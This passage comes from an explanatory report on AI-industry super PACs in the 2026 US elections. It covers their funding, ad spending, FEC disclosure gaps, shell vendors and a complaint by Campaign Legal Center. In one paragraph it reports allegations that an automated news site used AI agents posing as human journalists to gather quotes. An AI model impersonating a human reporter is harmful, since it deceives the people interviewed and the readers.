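Transformer also points to a change in the network's positions in spring 2026. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315, which Build American AI then endorsed too. Leading the Future came out in favor of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, after spending millions against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both measures. On both, the network moved toward the position of OpenAI, its smaller donor's company, and away from that of Andreessen Horowitz, its largest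 donor. This could reflect OpenAI's influence, but strict rules were also popular with voters, which gave a group trying to win elections its own reason to soften its message.

Critics reject the distinction between OpenAI and its executives. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the super PAC. There is also a financial link, because Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. The firm's interests overlap with OpenAI's but are not the same, and it has many other AI investments.

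Calling the PAC "OpenAI-backed" is accurate if it means that OpenAI's president supplied a third of the money and one of the company's top executives helped at the start. There is no documentary evidence that the company itself paid. "Andreessen Horowitz-backed" would be a better short description.

### Public First

Public First, a rival network founded by former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Like Leading the Future, it has a separate super PAC for each party, with Jobs and Democracy PAC supporting Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC supporting Republicans. A third super PAC, also called Public First, works with both parties. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, backs all three.

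The network wants developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage risks. It also supports export controls on advanced chips and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes Claude, described these aims when it announced its first gift to the nonprofit. Public First also wants a federal framework, but opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

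How each network moves its money affects what the public can learn about its donors. Leading the Future's largest known gifts went first to a super PAC, which had to name the donors. Public First collects most of its money through its nonprofit, Public First Action. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios. The FEC filings list the nonprofit as the source of that money, but not the nonprofit's own donors.

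Public First's announcements are even harder to check than Leading the Future's. By June 30, it said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then and was the only disclosed donor to the nonprofit, which argues for more transparency from AI companies. Even counting named individuals' gifts to its super PACs, the public could identify the source of less than a third of the total, compared with more than half of Leading the Future's announced $140 million.

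### Anthropic's gifts and their conditions

Anthropic announced two gifts of $20 million each to Public First Action, the first on February 12, 2026, and the second on July 21. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the terms of both gifts prohibit spending the money on federal, state or local elections.

The February announcement had not mentioned any such condition. It described the nonprofit's work as educating the public and promoting safeguards, but also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. Many news outlets interpreted the gift as campaign money. Bloomberg's headline, for example, was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

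Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* made the restriction public in April. Anthropic disclosed it after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. At the time, the company mentioned only federal elections. The July wording is broader, and Anthropic applied it to both gifts. In the two months before the April disclosure, neither Anthropic nor Public First corrected the impression that the company was financing campaigns. Transformer thinks this impression helped the network look like a credible counterweight and attract other donors.

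The condition limits what Anthropic's money can buy directly, but the money can still help the network's election work in two ways. First, the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's $40 million on education and keep unrestricted gifts for elections. Second, spending on education raises the amount it can lawfully spend on campaigns. Political activity may not be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could, under that reading, spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections.

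Some "education" also looks much like campaigning. Transformer describes a Public First Action advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. The tax authorities would not necessarily count it as political activity, because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

Anthropic's staff can give without these conditions. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May to the Public First super PAC, which may use it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Amodei and five other employees gave more than $2.2 million in total, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). Executives, employees, investors and other donors, some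 of them anonymous, gave the almost $30 million for the US elections that the Ukrainian headline attributes to Anthropic and OpenAI themselves.

If calling Leading the Future "OpenAI-backed" is misleading because the money came from Brockman personally, the same test should apply to Public First's campaign spending. But Anthropic itself gave $40 million to the Public First network's nonprofit and acknowledges it, while OpenAI denies giving anything to Leading the Future.

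### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance is a smaller super PAC backed by technology workers. Democratic organizers founded it to campaign for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and to oppose what they see as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. It had raised $741,777.63 by June 30 and hoped to reach $15 million during the election cycle, according to an Inc. article republished by the Center for Political Accountability (2026).

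Some OpenAI employees announced in July that together they would give it over $200,000, according to Quartz. That is far less than their president's $25 million, but it suggests that the two sides don't simply represent two companies. Employees who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Because of legal limits on gifts to candidates, that total would have required many donors or many separate gifts.

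Guardrails Alliance reported another $1.65 million in donations in October. That would bring its total to about $2.4 million, still far short of its goal. Hashim and Irwin found that by then it had spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future.

### Why the gap in cash was not a gap in spending

Leading the Future's lead committee had far more cash on June 30 than all these opponents combined.

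| Committee | Cash on June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $31.5 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | About $1.3 million |
| Public First | About $494,000 |
| Guardrails Alliance | Nearly $400,000 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Nearly $315,000 |

The four opposing committees had about $2.5 million between them, less than a twelfth of what Leading the Future had. Spending was much closer. Just before the New York primary on June 23, Leading the Future's network had spent $23.5 million on congressional races and Public First's super PACs had spent $16.6 million, according to OpenSecrets figures reported by Michigan Public.

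A few days later, another count put the safety side ahead. Fortune (2026) reported Transformer's totals of $22 million for groups that favor light regulation and nearly $28 million for groups that favor stricter rules. This count included a few more days of spending and some groups outside the two main networks. One of these was You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen started and which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores.

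The safety groups' balances were low largely because they had just spent their money. Jobs and Democracy PAC had about $1 million at the end of March, according to Axios. Over the next three months it received $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC and nearly $10 million from the nonprofit, and it ended June with $1.3 million. It must have spent about $13 million that quarter, much of it for Bores. That is more than half of what Leading the Future's network had spent on congressional races by late June.

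Public First's super PACs could also expect more money from the nonprofit, which had over $50 million in cash in April, according to Carson. Some of this was restricted money from Anthropic, and tax law limited how much of the rest could go to campaigns. But the transfers in the second quarter show that a substantial part was available.

In April, before those transfers became public, Transformer suggested that Public First might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections. The network's spending over the next three months disproved this. Leading the Future's advantage on June 30 was the money it had left to spend. The safety side continued to find new money in the fall. A new group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, according to Hashim and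 Irwin.

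## What the advertising reports show: which candidates the money reached

Super PACs report their advertising separately from their finances, and much sooner. A committee that runs an advertisement for or against a federal candidate usually has to tell the FEC within a day or two. These 24-hour and 48-hour reports show which candidates the network spent money to support or oppose. By December, the network had reported $37.6 million of this spending.

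### How the reports work

The deadline depends on how close the election is. Until the 20th day before it, a committee must file a report by the end of the second day after its independent expenditures on that election reach $10,000, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the report is due by the end of the next day. Spending in the last 24 hours before an election day needs no quick report and first appears in the committee's next periodic report.

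The reporting deadline is counted from when the public first sees the advertisement, not from when the committee pays for it. Under the rules published by the FEC (2023), the spending total includes binding contracts as well as payments. The committee must state whether it supported or opposed the candidate, and its treasurer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent.

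American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from June 10 is typical. It lists two payments in support of Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma: $101,980.44 for media placement and text messages, and $118,636.11 for media placement and production. It names the company that received the money but does not include the wording of the advertisements.

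Leading the Future itself has no such spending to report because a transfer to another committee is not a payment for a message about a candidate. The affiliate that buys the advertisement files the report. In December, Citation Needed listed $18.7 million for Think Big, $16.3 million for American Mission and $2.5 million for Building the Future. Apart from rounding, the three add up to the full $37.6 million.

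### Parties and candidates

The network made 243 independent expenditures, averaging about $155,000. They seem to have covered 50 candidates. Citation Needed describes them as covering "50 races", but the same page introduces its list of the largest beneficiaries and targets as the top eight of 50. The number of races is slightly lower. In South Carolina, for example, American Mission supported Senator Lindsey Graham and later his sister Darline, whom the governor had appointed to serve out his term.

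| Type of spending | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | 28% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0% |

The network therefore spent about the same amount on candidates of each party, but nearly half of the money spent on Democrats went toward opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. He was the only candidate the network opposed. Because he was running in a Democratic primary, the attacks helped other Democrats, not a Republican. Republicans accounted for 64 percent of the money spent in support of candidates.

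Republicans received more mainly because there were more of them. Transformer lists 17 candidates for Think Big (Bores and the 16 Democrats it supported), which leaves about 33 Republicans among the 50. The average was roughly $660,000 for a supported Democrat and $570,000 for a Republican. Without Darline Graham, who received $5.2 million, the Republican average drops to about $425,000.

Bores and Graham together account for 36 percent of the network's spending. The next largest amounts were far smaller, at $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, and $1.2 million for Julia Letlow, a Republican running for the Senate in Louisiana. Ben McAdams in Utah, Ritchie Torres in New York and Melissa Bean in Illinois, all Democrats, received about $1.1 million each.

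The balance of support shifted toward Republicans during the year. Around the start of July, Citation Needed showed $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. Support for Republicans then roughly doubled, while support for Democrats grew by less than half. Support for Graham, who won her party's nomination in an August runoff, probably accounts for over half of the Republican increase. Opposition spending rose by only $0.2 million, so the network practically stopped attacking candidates after the New York primary.

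### Primaries, safe seats and contested races

The network spent most of its money on primaries. If WIRED's figure of about $10 million for the general election is right, about $27 million, nearly three-quarters of the total, went to primaries.

In a safe seat, the primary is often the only election in which money could change who goes to Congress. Jackson and Bean were running in heavily Democratic districts around Chicago, where the winner of the March primary was almost certain to win in November. The network also pledged $1.5 million for three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News described their districts as reliably Republican, but all three had primary opponents, and outside money could have decided those races. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission concentrated on crowded Republican primaries in Texas, where retirements and redistricting had opened up several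 seats.

Sledge took the direct expenditures of Leading the Future's network and Public First's from FEC records, and used independent race ratings to identify the general-election races that either party could have won. Only 5 percent of the money had gone to those races.

The two networks had spent $8.5 million on the general election in addition to their $50.7 million on primaries, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Five percent of the combined $59.2 million is about $3 million. Leading the Future accounted for about $2.3 million of that, because 31 percent of its $7.4 million in general-election spending had gone to races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated competitive, according to Sledge's analysis, which Bot Mutiny cites.

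The networks spent most of their money on primaries, and Sledge found that most of that primary money went to races in which the outcome was in doubt. The 5 percent figure therefore means that they avoided close contests between a Republican and a Democrat, not close races altogether.

Leading the Future's part of the figure also depends on a single race, Graham's, which was the only competitive general-election contest in which it had spent money. *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger* (Wu, 2026) reported that the seat was still widely considered reliably Republican in mid-September, although some polls had made Democrats more hopeful. By that earlier view, Leading the Future would have spent nothing on competitive general-election races.

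Sledge's data end on October 26, eight days before the election, and the network kept spending after that. Even if all $5.2 million for Graham, including the runoff spending, counted as general-election money, it would be 14 percent of the final total. The true share is probably between 6 and 14 percent, unless the network entered another close race in the last week.

### Why so little went to contested general elections

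Some of the drop after the primaries is unsurprising, because a group that works mainly through primaries in safe seats has little left to achieve there once its candidates are nominees. But Leading the Future still spent about $5 million on uncompetitive general-election races, while keeping tens of millions in the bank and mostly staying out of the races that would decide control of Congress.

Sledge attributes the drop to public hostility to AI. That fits the timing, but it doesn't easily explain why Public First cut back even more sharply, since the public mood should have favored its campaign for stricter rules. Its super PACs had spent $16.6 million by the New York primary but only $1.1 million on the general election by October 26. Voters may have come to distrust any AI industry money, whichever side it was on, or both networks may have had other reasons to cut back.

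Leading the Future was also open about its support for data centers, the most unpopular part of its agenda. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported at the end of August that the network was starting Building the Future, a super PAC for supporters of data centers, just as opposition to the centers was becoming a major election issue. However, Graham was the only candidate Building the Future supported.

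A preference for candidates who were sure to win would explain the choice of seats better than it would explain the amount spent. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop regulation. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits" rather than to persuade politicians who disagreed. Safe seats suit both aims because their holders are likely to stay in Congress for years. A network that works with both parties also has reason to avoid close general elections, where helping one party's candidate could antagonize the other party's leaders. But the network could have spent far more than $7.4 million on this strategy.

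The network may have kept the total low to save money for later, either for the next election or as a visible threat. It may also have doubted that it could replace what it spent. Public First's spokesman said of Leading the Future that "its biggest backers are walking away", according to Bot Mutiny. Public First is a rival, but the lead committee did report no donations for July through September.

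These explanations are compatible, and neither expenditure reports nor cash balances show motives. The press most often cites public hostility, but that explanation comes from outside observers and opponents. The evidence probably best supports a combination of explanations, in which the network's strategy was mostly complete after the primaries, and the public mood and lack of new donations gave it little reason to expand.

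### What the advertisements said

In an investigation for Bellingcat, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that their messages varied with the audience. In Utah, Think Big praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements, and neither mentioned AI. Public First's committees also changed their tone toward Trump depending on which party's voters they wanted to reach.

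One of the network's first advertisements backed Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC and was seeking an open seat in a safely Republican district. It called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". The closest it came to mentioning AI was "promoting American technology investment" in the race against China, according to Gold's late 2025 CNN report, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

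American Mission spent about $372,000 to air the advertisement, The Texas Tribune reported, using data from the tracking firm AdImpact. The group's total spending on Gober, which can include production, mail and text messages as well as airtime, had reached about $747,000 by late February. By AdImpact's count, the group paid for nearly half of all advertising supporting him in the primary, which he won.

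Critics object that such advertising hides why the sponsor is interested. A voter who saw the name American Mission and a message about Trump could not easily tell that AI investors had paid for it. But candidates usually notice who spends money on their behalf, Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune. The winner may therefore feel indebted to an industry whose role in the race most voters could not see. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, said the super PACs were "expecting a return on that investment".

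The ordinary reason for this is that campaign advertisements have to use whatever will win votes. NBC News Clone's *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, a copy of a February 2026 NBC News report, reports that groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long done the same. Leading the Future used a questionnaire and public records to choose candidates for their views on AI, but it did not need voters to share its reasons. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson defended his own side's advertising similarly, saying that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind".

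Praise for Trump was also common in Republican primaries. More than 70 percent of advertisements for Republican House and Senate candidates mentioned him, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). In that respect the Gober advertisement was no more deceptive than most, but the critics' complaint about disclosure still stands. Gober's victory is also little evidence of what his voters think of AI regulation, because the network never asked them to consider it.

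Other advertisements took the same approach. Think Big's spots for Jackson and Bean mentioned their votes for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. ArcaMax quotes one that praised Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, for "standing up to big pharma", and another that used Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah.

The campaign against Bores was different at first, because Think Big's opening advertisement openly attacked him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level, Gold reported. By February the group was also attacking him over his former job at the software company Palantir. One advertisement said "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE," referring to the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores says he left Palantir because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, whose company gave American Mission $250,000, co-founded Palantir.

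This change suggests that the network did not consider AI regulation its best argument with Democratic voters in New York. It may have left AI out of its other advertisements because voters cared more about other subjects, or because they disliked its position on AI. The ordinary campaign reason could explain either decision, but the critics' objection is stronger if voters disliked the position, because those who knew the sponsor's aims might then have rejected its candidate.

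### Why trackers disagree

Several websites compile running totals from the same public FEC reports, but their published figures for Darline Graham range from $1.2 million to $5.2 million.

| Source and date | What it counts | Support for Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed, before the election | American Mission | $1.19 million |
| Citation Needed, before the election | American Mission and Fellowship PAC | $2.29 million |
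| Bot Mutiny, to October 26 | Leading the Future network, general election only | About $2.3 million |
| Transformer, December 1 | Building the Future | $2.51 million |
| Citation Needed, December | American Mission and Building the Future | $5.2 million |

Much of the difference comes from which committees each figure includes. Fellowship PAC is a cryptocurrency super PAC outside the Leading the Future network, so the $2.29 million combines money from two industries. The $2.51 million covers only Building the Future. Subtracting it from the $5.2 million leaves about $2.7 million for American Mission, more than twice what the earliest figure shows. The two totals of about $2.3 million match by chance, since only one includes cryptocurrency money and the runoff.

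Even the largest figure excludes spending by MAGA Inc., the pro-Trump super PAC to which the Brockmans, who also fund the network, gave $25 million. MAGA Inc. spent more than $827,000 on Graham's behalf, according to Michigan Public's *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP nomination for U.S. Senate in South Carolina* (2026). That spending doesn't belong in a total for Leading the Future, but it may be relevant to how much AI donors helped Graham.

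The date of the count can matter even more. The Campaign Finance Dashboard lists $3.4 million in spending by Think Big on three candidates, but its newest entry dates from March 11. By December, Transformer showed $18.79 million for the same committee, compared with Citation Needed's $18.7 million. The trackers agree closely when they count the same committee at the same time. Even up-to-date trackers can miss the latest spending. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* warns that new items may not appear at once because committees file on different schedules.

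Amended filings create another difficulty, because a tracker that keeps both the old and corrected versions of a report will count the same advertisement twice. Transformer's tracker does not do this. Double counting can also happen because committees must list their quickly reported expenditures again in the next periodic report. The Campaign Finance Dashboard includes two payments of $81,623 for direct mail against Bores, dated February 4 and February 13, and adds both to its total. They may be two mailings at the same price or one mailing that Think Big reported twice, and only the original filings could show which.

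## What the federal reports leave out: the nonprofit, state committees and payments through new companies

Even an accurate tracker can count only what committees report to the FEC, and much of the Leading the Future network's activity is missing from those reports or hard to see in them. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors or list most of its spending. Its state committees file with state agencies instead. Think Big and American Mission report their payments to the FEC, but through April 2026 nearly all the money went to two new companies, so the public could not see which firms did the work.

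### Build American AI's budget

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can run advertisements that name a candidate and comment on the candidate's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat," it only has to tell the Internal Revenue Service once a year how much money it raised, according to NOTUS. However, a nonprofit usually must report to the FEC any television or radio advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election. That requirement doesn't cover online posts and videos.

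If Build American AI's financial year matches the calendar year, its annual tax return for 2026 is due in May 2027, and an extension could move the deadline to November 2027, a year after the election. The return should show the group's total income and spending and its best-paid contractors, but the public version leaves out donors' names.

Until then, most of what is known about the group's budget comes from the network's own statements. In late 2025 the network announced a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, which Build American AI helped run. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) reports that the nonprofit later said it had $50 million in cash reserves. Ecarma, who writes a newsletter critical of wealthy technology donors, attributes the figure to NBC News.

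If the $50 million figure is accurate, the nonprofit may have had more cash than Leading the Future, which held $31.5 million on June 30. The $50 million would also account for most of the gap between the network's announced fundraising and its federal filings. But no public filing confirms the figure, and the network's other announcements probably counted pledges as money raised.

Federal filings account for very little of this money. Leading the Future reported only one payment to Build American AI through the end of March 2026, a $500,000 donation on October 9, 2025. The donation, which NOTUS misreported as $5 million, would have covered a twentieth of the $10 million campaign. If the network spent the full amount, most of it must have come from donors who gave directly to the nonprofit.

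### Build American AI's campaigns

Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, told Politico in January 2026 that the industry would do better to talk about reviving American manufacturing and tools that help consumers. Campaign Legal Center cites the interview in its FEC complaint. Much of the group's later work defended data centers, which most voters in both parties opposed by September, according to Ecarma. One post the group shared began, "Data centers are not evil," and described them as providers of jobs and services.

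At the end of August, Axios reported that the network was starting a push for data centers in battleground states. This complicates Sledge's finding that the network mostly avoided contested general elections. Sledge used direct expenditures in FEC records, which would not include most of a nonprofit's issue advertising, and such advertising could have reached voters in close races. It is unknown how much the network spent this way or whether the spending helped any candidate.

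Build American AI also paid social media influencers to spread its message. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May 2026 that it was funding what she called "a coordinated influence campaign." The campaign began with lifestyle influencers, who promoted the American AI industry, and it also paid influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. Competition with China was already one of the network's main public arguments. People who follow a lifestyle influencer have little reason to expect political advertising. No FEC report would show how much each influencer received.

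In June, the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the AI industry, reported on fake social media accounts connected to Build American AI. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, appeared to belong to a real opponent of AI. It posted pro-China and anti-innovation views, and memes that encouraged violence to stop the spread of AI. Politico later called it a "strawman" for the views that Leading the Future attributed to its opponents.

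Build American AI answered that the accounts were not a "core part of their strategy" but did not deny a connection to them, so the Midas Project's main finding is probably right. It is less clear how many people saw the accounts or took them for real critics. The tactic could do harm even on a small scale, because it attributes support for violence to people who want AI regulated. It also differs from ordinary negative advertising, whose viewers can at least find out that an opponent paid for it.

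The evidence about The Wire By Acutus, an automated news website, is weaker. In April, the publication Model Republic linked the website to Leading the Future and alleged that the site used AI agents posing as human journalists to request interviews. Tom's Hardware reported that the site had published nearly 100 articles containing real quotes gathered by these fake writers.

Even if the site used fake reporters, that wouldn't show that Leading the Future was behind it. Model Republic found that the site's articles closely matched the super PAC's policy goals and targeted researchers and advocates who were skeptical of rapid AI development. This suggests a connection, but anyone who opposed AI regulation could have published similar articles. Leading the Future's reports through March 2026 list no payment to the site, but the nonprofit or a consultant could have paid for it. A contract, a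 payment record or an admission would be much stronger evidence than the similarity of the content.

### State committees

On March 4, 2026, Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state elections. The federal report lists the payment but not how the committee used it. To find out, Campaign Legal Center searched the Florida Division of Elections' database. As of April 30, Leading the Future was the committee's only contributor. Apart from a bank, the committee's only vendor was Summit Ridge Media Group, which American Mission also used for its federal advertising.

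American Mission Florida supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor. Governors matter to the network because they can sign or veto state AI laws, and it wants to prevent strict state rules while there is no national law. If the committee spent all $3 million on Donalds, the network spent more on him than on any federal candidate except Darline Graham. The totals for federal races don't include this spending.

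In April, Florida Politics reported a poll that put Donalds at 50 percent in the Republican primary, with gains of 14 points in the Tampa Bay media market and 7 points in the Panhandle. The report linked these gains to the committee's advertising. The advertising may have helped, but a poll can't separate its effect from that of Donalds's own campaign or other groups' spending. The regional results are also less reliable than the statewide figure because they come from only part of the poll's sample.

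The Florida payment is the only one to a state committee in Leading the Future's reports through March. At its launch, the network said it would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, but these reports list no payments to committees in any of the four states. The network may still have spent money there, because donors can give directly to a state committee without going through a federal super PAC.

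Finding such gifts requires a separate search in each state because states have their own disclosure agencies, deadlines and reporting categories. A committee's name may not include "Leading the Future". The $3 million for Florida appears in both federal and state records, so adding the two would count it twice.

### The Delaware companies

The gap in the two super PACs' reports concerns who received the money, not how much they spent. On October 30, 2025, someone registered two companies in Delaware, Lantern Production Consultants LLC and Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Think Big had registered with the FEC 15 days earlier and American Mission in August. In December, both super PACs began paying the companies for advertising. Campaign Legal Center added up the payments through April 20, 2026:

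| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Company paid | Lantern Production Consultants | Summit Ridge Media Group |
| Independent expenditures | $4,988,061 | $4,123,003 |
| Other costs | $1,511,386 | $29,879 |
| Total paid to the company | $6,499,447 | $4,152,882 |
| Share of the super PAC's spending | 96.8% | 95.1% |

The complaint puts American Mission's share at 94.4 percent, but that figure leaves out the $29,879 in other costs.

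Together, the companies received $10.65 million in itemized payments in less than five months. By December, Think Big and American Mission had reported about $35 million in independent expenditures. If the two groups kept buying all their advertising through the same companies, as they had through April, an estimated total of well over $30 million passed through those companies.

The list also shows some of Think Big's spending beyond reported advertising. Through April, this included about $600,000 for polling and another $600,000 for texting services. One payment of $13,500 has no stated purpose.

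### What the complaint alleges

Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint with the FEC on May 5, 2026. The complaint relies on the section of federal law that requires a political committee to give the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. Think Big and American Mission named Lantern and Summit Ridge. The dispute is over whether they also had to name the firms that Lantern and Summit Ridge paid.

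Usually a committee doesn't have to. If it hires an advertising agency and the agency hires a film crew, the committee reports only its payment to the agency. The FEC accepted this in a 1983 advisory opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, but its reasoning depended on the relationship between the campaign and its vendor. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail each part of that reasoning:

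| The vendor in the 1983 opinion | Campaign Legal Center's evidence about the two companies |
|---|---|
| Was separate from the campaign and shared no staff | Both formed on the same day, shortly before the super PACs began advertising |
| Negotiated its contract at arm's length, as an independent business would | Each super PAC sent almost all its spending to one company |
| Expected to have other clients | No other clients found, apart from American Mission Florida |

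The group also found no websites or public contact details for the companies, only addresses at mail centers in Nevada. It considers the range of services implausible for new businesses. Lantern's work for Think Big supposedly included research, polling, television and print advertising, direct mail and several kinds of consulting, which campaigns usually buy from different specialists. Campaign Legal Center concludes that the companies were "payment clearinghouses" that passed the money to the real vendors, and that the super PACs were required to name those vendors.

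In three earlier cases that the group cites, the FEC took action over payments routed through a vendor. The clearest concerned Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate in Louisiana. He hired a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke and paid it through his media vendor to keep its name out of his reports. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. The third involved a company that an official in Steve Stockman's congressional campaign had started.

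The evidence in those cases was more direct, because investigators could name the person or firm that received the hidden money, or show that a campaign official ran the vendor. Campaign Legal Center has not identified the firms behind Lantern and Summit Ridge, and it acknowledges that public records don't show whether the companies have officers or employees of their own. Its circumstantial evidence may be enough at this stage, because the FEC needs only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred to open an investigation, in which it could obtain contracts and bank records.

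### Why the vendors matter

Knowing the vendors would help outsiders check whether the super PACs' advertising was independent of candidates' campaigns. Under FEC rules, a super PAC and a campaign that share a vendor may have coordinated illegally if the vendor uses or passes on certain information about the campaign's plans. Sharing a vendor does not prove coordination, but outsiders can hardly look for shared vendors if the reports list only Lantern or Summit Ridge.

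Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests more ordinary reasons for hiding the vendors. Some vendors may not have wanted to be publicly linked to opponents of AI regulation. Others may have worried about their standing with their own party, since politicians often expect consultants to work for only one side. The group offers these reasons only as possibilities.

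The arrangement also appears outside the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against Lead Left PAC, which advertised in Democratic primaries, and against Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas. If the FEC accepted the center's argument, the decision could affect many committees unrelated to AI.

### How the super PACs could defend themselves

Any formal answer Think Big and American Mission have sent to the FEC will normally stay confidential while the case is open, but an earlier case points to a likely defense. In 2020, Campaign Legal Center accused President Trump's campaign committees of concealing payments to vendors and staff. In a later lawsuit, the group said the committees had routed more than $750 million through two firms connected to the campaign, including American Made Media Consultants (Campaign Legal Center, 2022).

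Three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss that complaint. They held that a committee must name the people or firms that a company pays in turn only if the company is "merely a conduit." They also called the rules uncertain, partly because Campaign Legal Center itself had petitioned the FEC to expand them. The group disputes this reading and sued over the dismissal. In May 2026 it said the lawsuit was ongoing.

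On the commissioners' reading, Think Big and American Mission could argue that Lantern and Summit Ridge did real work, such as planning the advertising and choosing and supervising the specialists. That would make the two companies general contractors rather than conduits, even if they had few clients. They were only six months old when the complaint was filed, and new firms often start with one large client. Their mail-center addresses don't prove much either, since American Mission's own FEC address is also a private mailbox.

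This defense would be much weaker if the companies had no staff or the super PACs chose the specialists themselves. Common control seems likely, because the two companies were formed on the same day to serve two halves of one network. It is less clear whether this was illegal, because the commissioners have not agreed on how independent a vendor must be.

### Whether the FEC can act

The FEC could not have acted on the complaint during the campaign. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, but it had only two. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, about a year before Campaign Legal Center filed. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* reported in October 2026 that the agency still could not enforce the law, in an election cycle forecast to be the most expensive on record.

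According to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026), FEC staff continued to publish reports and flag problems such as missing data. They could therefore ask Think Big about the $13,500 payment with no stated purpose, but could not force it to reveal who was behind Lantern.

By early December, the Federal Election Commission was close to regaining a quorum. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Senate Rules Committee had approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote. The full Senate was due to vote on them on the evening of December 7. Issue One, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, described the quorum as restored in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, but it issued that statement before the vote.

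Even with four commissioners, an investigation would need all four votes. The two sitting members are Democrats, so both new Republicans would have to agree with them. The Republicans who dismissed the complaint about Trump's committees read the disclosure rule narrowly, though Stow and Woodson could read it differently.

The FEC also had more than 300 enforcement matters waiting, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. The payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge began in December 2025, so that limit won't start to apply to them until December 2030, and commissioners might reasonably deal with older cases first. Federal law lets a complainant such as Campaign Legal Center sue if the FEC fails to act within 120 days, and that period ended in early September. A court could order the FEC to act on the complaint, but any decision would come too late to tell voters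 in November who had made the advertisements.

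## What the election results show: the New York primary, the South Carolina Senate race and the win rate

The Leading the Future network spent more than a third of its advertising money on two races. In New York, it spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, who lost to a candidate with much the same views on AI. In South Carolina, it spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, who also lost.

### New York's 12th District

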